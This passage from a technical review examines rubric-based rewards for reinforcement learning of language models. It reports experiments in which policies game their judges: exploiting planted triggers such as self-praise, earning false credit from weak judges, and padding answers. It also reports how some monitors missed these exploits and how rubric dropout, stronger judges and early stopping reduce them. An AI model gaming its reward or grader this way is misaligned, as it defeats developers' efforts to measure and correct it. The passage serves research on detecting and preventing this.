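To test this, they used ArmoRM as a proxy for people's true preferences. They put all rewards on a common scale, then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. The table shows three of these reward models.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
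|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, differences reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the reward model that ranked answers perfectly raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because gains from an inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse.

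This theory is about policy gradient methods, so it can't directly explain the RLCF result, which Viswanathan and colleagues obtained with DPO. Halving every checklist score would change neither the preference labels nor the policy. The size of the score differences affects only which pairs survive the filter. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", Skywork-Reward gave two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A filter that keeps pairs with large score differences would be more likely to keep this pair under Skywork-Reward and teach the policy an arbitrary preference.

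Viswanathan and colleagues tested one part of the filter. Selecting pairs by the difference in total score worked about as well as selecting them by the largest difference on a single item, as long as they discarded no more than 40% of pairs. They conclude that the checklist scores, rather than the method of filtering, probably account for the gain.

A more plausible explanation for RLCF's results is that its reward is more accurate on the policy's own answers, which are the answers DPO trains on. Among the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, the one that ranked other models' answers best was the worst at ranking the policy's answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that training results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM are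 built on Gemma and Llama, while the policy and the checklist judge are both Qwen models. The shared base model can't be the whole explanation, because training on the same Qwen judge's scores without a checklist produced a poor policy. People could test the accuracy explanation by labelling pairs of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and comparing those labels with each reward's choices.

Benchmark accuracy is also of some use in predicting training results. *RewardBench 2* found that low scores roughly predicted poor results, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, compared its measures with people's preferences between policies trained with the reward models. Accuracy was among the best predictors, and the benchmark's overall correlation with those preferences was 0.77.

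For GRPO, the spread of rewards among answers to the same question is a better candidate, and rubrics can increase it. *ARBOR* (2026) trained search agents whose answers to a question often all succeeded or all failed. Adding rubric scores created differences in 32% to 42% of these tied groups, and helped most where every answer had failed. The comparison was with checking only the final answer, not with a judge's overall score. Combining the verdicts into one score can also reduce the spread. On HealthBench prompts, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that separate rewards for qualities such as accuracy and completeness varied more between a policy's answers than their weighted average did.

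The advantage can fade as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked the spread of rewards within groups of answers for 700 training steps and found that it shrank steadily. When the spread disappeared, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion. A larger spread is not necessarily useful, because GRPO usually cancels uniform scaling of the rewards, and judge errors can also add to the spread.

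### Newer models and laboratories' reports

Training runs with newer judges mostly confirm that rubric rewards improve a policy but don't repeat the comparison with overall scores. *Autorubric* trained Qwen3-4B on instructions with expert-written criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter. That result comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which was chosen on the same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4 mini graded newly sampled answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

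Tests without rubrics give better evidence that the improvement is real. *RubricArmor* reports that every rubric method it tested raised the AlpacaEval win rates of three small Qwen policies. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on rubrics drawn from scientific and technical documents, and it improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents. Both results compare a trained policy with the same model before training, so another reward might have worked as well.

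These comparisons often omit another baseline, which is training a model to imitate good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on answers that came with its rubric dataset. This raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.0, compared with 45.6 after training on a weighted sum of verdicts. For Qwen3-8B, imitation raised the average from 44.0 to 49.9, compared with 50.4 for the weighted sum. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, however, a model trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4% on HealthBench, lower than the models trained with any of the rewards. The value of a rubric reward therefore depends partly on what good answers a developer already has.

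Comparisons with conventional reward models are also rare. In Alibaba's OpenRS experiment, a policy trained by scoring each answer separately against criteria was only slightly better than one trained with a conventional reward model.

Some papers still use the same judge for training and testing. Tkachenko and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for both, although two other judges ranked their trained policies in the same order. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge every criterion in training and to grade the agents on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. The paper's reward weights criteria at 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, subtracts points for faults and never falls below zero.

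NAVER's report gives the gain from each stage of training. The clinical part of KMed-31B, in the version that answers without reasoning first, began at 22.95 on HealthBench Hard. Imitating answers from a stronger model added 7.55 points, and training on a single score with fixed rubrics then added 12.47. The last stage, in which Gemma 4 31B wrote new rubrics from four other models' answers and the policy's current ones and then gave separate yes/no verdicts, added 3.07. The gains on HealthBench Professional followed the same pattern. The stages ran in sequence on different data, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. None of the figures is adjusted for answer length.

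NAVER then merged this clinical model with three others trained on medical questions that have reference answers. Compared with the original Gemma model, the merged model gained most on attention to context (from 9.0 to 36.2) and completeness (from 21.4 to 45.8). It gained less on accuracy (from 34.9 to 44.0), and its score for communication quality fell slightly, from 73.0 to 69.8. These changes come from the whole training process, including the imitation stage, which taught the model to ask for missing information.

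The reasoning version of KMed-31B scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 42.3 for Claude Opus 5, but adjusting for length changes the order of the models. Other medical developers also use rubrics. According to NAVER's report, Baichuan-M2 is trained with a simulated patient and a model that generates clinical rubrics.

Rubric training can also reduce a model's knowledge. The report cites ConRub-Med, a project that trained Qwen3-32B on rubric rewards. The model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. To avoid this trade-off, NAVER trained separate models and then merged them. The merged model's scores on four medical exam benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly.

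## How training exploits wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

Rubric rewards usually improve a policy at first. If training goes on long enough, the judge's score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Sometimes the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet. Other times the answers meet the criteria, but the rubric leaves out something important, which a better judge can't fix.

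### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Suppose an answer to the woman with diabetes should earn a point for naming two warning signs, but the judge gives the point to any answer that claims to cover all the important safety points. If 2% of the untrained policy's answers make that claim and none names the signs, the judge's false positive rate on those answers is 2%. Because the claim earns a point, GRPO makes it more likely. Once every answer makes the claim and still none names the signs, the false positive rate is 100%. A judge that gave the point to a random 2% of answers would start with the same false positive rate, but the policy couldn't raise it by changing what it wrote.

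Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. They found that errors a policy can learn to trigger may make progress stall or reverse. In one experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it added too little to the reward.

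Ordinary judges have such triggers too. Some give credit for short phrases that contain no answer, and in one training run 94% of a policy's outputs turned into such a phrase. Other systematic errors do little harm because the policy can't trigger them. In a coding experiment, faulty unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't suffer and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

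An error rate measured on fixed answers therefore probably understates the danger. Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis because there are no direct measurements during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from a judge without reference answers. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge's scoring to see when a policy would find them. They trained Qwen3-4B with the judge's ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They used the ordinary score to measure quality. They tried four features on each of two tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight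 combinations. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
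| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy was slowest to learn self-praise, which at first tended to appear in poor answers. A feature that appears in good answers is reinforced along with them, so the policy learns it sooner. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that a short test run can miss a weakness that the policy would exploit in a longer one.

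Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features.

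### False credit from a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied judges' naturally occurring errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either a weak one, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

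On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts. The paper reports 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The error rates as usually defined are higher. The panel's score of 0.25 suggests that the answers met about a quarter of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o mini marked roughly 14% of the unmet criteria as met (10.3 / 75) and 27% of the met ones as unmet (6.8 / 25).

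Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts and looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous test. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose an answer to the woman with diabetes newly earns credit for three criteria: warning signs (weight 3), reassurance about needles (weight 2) and plain language (weight 1). If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for warning signs, the exploitation rate is 3 / 6, or 50%.

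With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For larger policies (Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters), the rate with the weak judge in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to fool the judge, because chance errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out. But the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so wrong credits were building up. Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1 with the physicians' rubrics, support this. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319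 and stayed close to it.

The two judges had scored much closer together on fixed answers. When compared with medical experts' verdicts on answers by older GPT-4 models, GPT-4o mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, about the same as the strong judge, so some of its 15% to 21% may be mistakes by the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they required all three panel judges to reject a criterion, but that doesn't rule out errors that all three share.

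GPT-5.4 then explained 53,447 verdicts that wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The table adds an example of each failure, using the diabetes question.

| Failure | Share | Example from the study | Diabetes illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Several examples pass, though the criterion wants at least three, each explained | One warning sign passes for two |
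| Crediting what the answer leaves unsaid | 34.6% | A recommendation passes without the required reason for it | "Start insulin" passes for explaining why she needs it |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | A related concept passes for the one the criterion names | "Injections get easier" passes for saying that the needles are short |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were similar and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently exploited the judges by writing text that nearly met each criterion, rather than by depending on one strange trick.

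A second experiment with GPT-4o mini as the training judge had a similar result. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its HealthBench Hard answers every 20 steps. Scores from both judges rose until about step 240. Claude's then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Answers from late in training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

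### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

The medical policy trained with the strong judge is a better test of the rubric, because fewer of the verdicts it was trained on were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them.

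| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong, padded or irrelevant. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from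 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. These correlations don't establish that the rubric's balance caused the decline. Showing that would require training again with different weights or added penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

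The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they made it harder for a long answer to win. The comparison would be stronger if doctors had judged the same pairs.

On HealthBench conversations, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns correctness and faults. But that can't explain the smaller fall in overall quality, because the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics and the judges giving these ratings didn't see them. The different prompts are a more likely cause.

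The medical training runs from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and NAVER fit the same pattern. In these runs, summed verdicts led to less appropriate or much longer answers.

### Over-optimisation of preference reward models

Reward models trained on preference labels have the same problem. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that as a policy trains against such a model, quality rises with the reward at first, then declines. Yang and colleagues identify the same pattern, called over-optimisation, in their rubric experiments.

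The errors arise differently, though. A preference-trained reward model can learn from its labels that longer and attractively formatted answers tend to win, which may explain Skywork-Reward's poor results on RM-Bench's hard pairs. A rubric can encourage long answers even if neither the labels nor the judge favour length, because a longer answer has room to meet more criteria.

Gains from rubrics and from overall scores can both disappear after adjustment for length. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained Qwen2.5-7B once on a judge's overall scores and once on human-written rubrics. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.0% to 42.2% with the overall scores and to 46.4% with the rubrics. After adjustment for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training, 26.9% with the overall scores and 28.0% with the rubrics. The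 judge was a prompted language model, and a reward model trained on preference labels might have done better or worse.

Rubrics at least let developers see which criteria the judge wrongly credited and which kinds of criteria account for the rising score. It is unknown whether a policy takes longer to exploit rubric rewards or rewards based on overall preference labels. Testing this would require training copies of the same policy on each reward and having independent judges evaluate their answers at equal intervals.

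### Better judges and penalties for faults

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against false positives that a policy can trigger during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A stronger judge is the best-supported defence against wrong verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, switching the judge to GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of GPT-5.4's comparisons with the untrained one.

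A stronger judge can also make hacking harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited every judge that didn't reason before answering, whatever its size, but policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the judge used for evaluation. In another experiment, training a judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses, but a new search still found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time. Averaging several judges does not remove the errors they share.

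Adding criteria that penalise faults might correct a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion, but the evidence for this is slight. Rezaei and colleagues tested a similar change by adding RLCF's fixed requirements, which call for a direct answer without irrelevant material, to every human-written rubric. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, while the score on held-out human rubrics fell from 61.0 to 59.4. This is consistent with the original rubrics overvaluing content, though differences this small may be due to chance. Penalties also work only if the judge notices the fault, and a false medical claim is harder to spot than a missing topic.

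### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every bad behavior a policy will learn. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model or the previous version of the policy. The language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric.

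For example, a rubric might give full marks for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds a correct but irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same marks as one without it. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion against unnecessary detail.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far the rubric can mislead an update:

distance between the rubric's update and the ideal update ≤ S × (sum of the missing criteria's weights)

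S measures how much the policy's answer probabilities change when its parameters change. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric lowers the bound if the criterion and its weight are right. The bound assumes correct verdicts and doesn't cover mistaken new criteria.

OnlineRubrics raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate to 31.5% when it compared the policy with the starting model, and to 30.4% when it used the previous policy instead. The corresponding Arena-Hard win rates were 55.7% and 56.5%, compared with 52.4% for the human rubrics alone and 53.8% for those rubrics plus the fixed requirements. These results suggest that the answers got better, not just longer. However, Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure how many credits the judge gave wrongly or whether quality later declined, so the experiment doesn't establish that new criteria prevent exploitation. Only about 8% of the added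 criteria were in the group concerned with gaming.

Yang and colleagues did measure decline, and they tested a much simpler change to training. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, the same ones for every answer in a group. A phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns no reward when that criterion is dropped. For the 8B policy, dropping half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% in medicine.

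Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 for ordinary training. Each condition had only one run.

*RubricArmor* works earlier, repairing faults in the rubric before training starts, so developers could combine it with either of these methods.

### Rubrics aimed at the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers matter most. Their starting point is a standard result for a policy trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting model. The ideal trained policy gives an answer y the probability

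π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0.5 by e⁵, or about 148. Some 63% of the trained policy's answers then come from what was the top tenth by reward. Mistakes among poor answers hardly matter, because the policy rarely writes them any more.

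Suppose a reward ranks all answers correctly except the best tenth, whose order it reverses. As β shrinks and the policy moves further from its starting point, its win rate against the starting model rises to about 92.5% and then falls back towards 90%. With a correct reward, it would approach 100%. The theory reproduces over-optimisation, but it assumes the reward depends only on an answer's true quality. A judge that gives credit for padding violates that assumption because it can give different rewards to equally good answers.

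Zhang and colleagues apply the idea by collecting answers from strong models and scoring them with an initial rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or refines criteria to tell them apart, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the rubric required them to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Policies trained on the refined rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 for those trained on rubrics written from the prompt alone. With longer training, performance under the simpler rubrics peaked early and fell rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

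The rubrics also remained weak on pairs of good answers, where accuracy matters according to the theory. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 40.3% of these pairs before refinement and 47.9% after refinement with the most varied set of answers. Ties counted as wrong, so these figures don't show that the rubrics were worse than guessing, though many good answers were still hard to separate. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the pairs, which probably inflated the agreement. Of the changes made to the medical rubrics, 16.7% required explicit statements and 6.6% introduced penalties, so refinement may do little to reduce the excess of criteria that reward inclusion.

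### Early stopping and an overall check

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than Rubric Dropout did. Yang and colleagues' ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. The peak is hard to recognise, though, because it doesn't show up in the training judge's score.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then compare the probability the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric in view:

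gap = average per token of [log P(answer given the prompt) − log P(answer given the prompt and rubric)]

The gap is negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-judge medical run, both peaked at step 250. The policy scored 0.291 on HealthBench at that step and 0.277 at step 450.

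This method can detect when a policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not what the rubric omits. In the run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the final policy lost to the untrained model when the judges had no rubric.

Researchers can also detect exploitation from training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers and looks for features that spread as the reward rises. Without access to the quality score, it detected all six cases of exploitation and estimated when each began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three. All six runs contained a planted weakness that the policy had exploited, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

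An overall judgement, made without the rubric and kept out of training, can catch faults that no criterion mentions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, it revealed a decline that better verdicts on the same rubric did not. Its value depends on keeping it out of training, because a policy trained on overall scores can learn to exploit them too, as the length-adjusted AlpacaEval results suggest. Answers that exploit the training judge's weaknesses can also mislead a separate judge that shares them. The safest check is to have people who know the subject regularly compare the current policy's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which.
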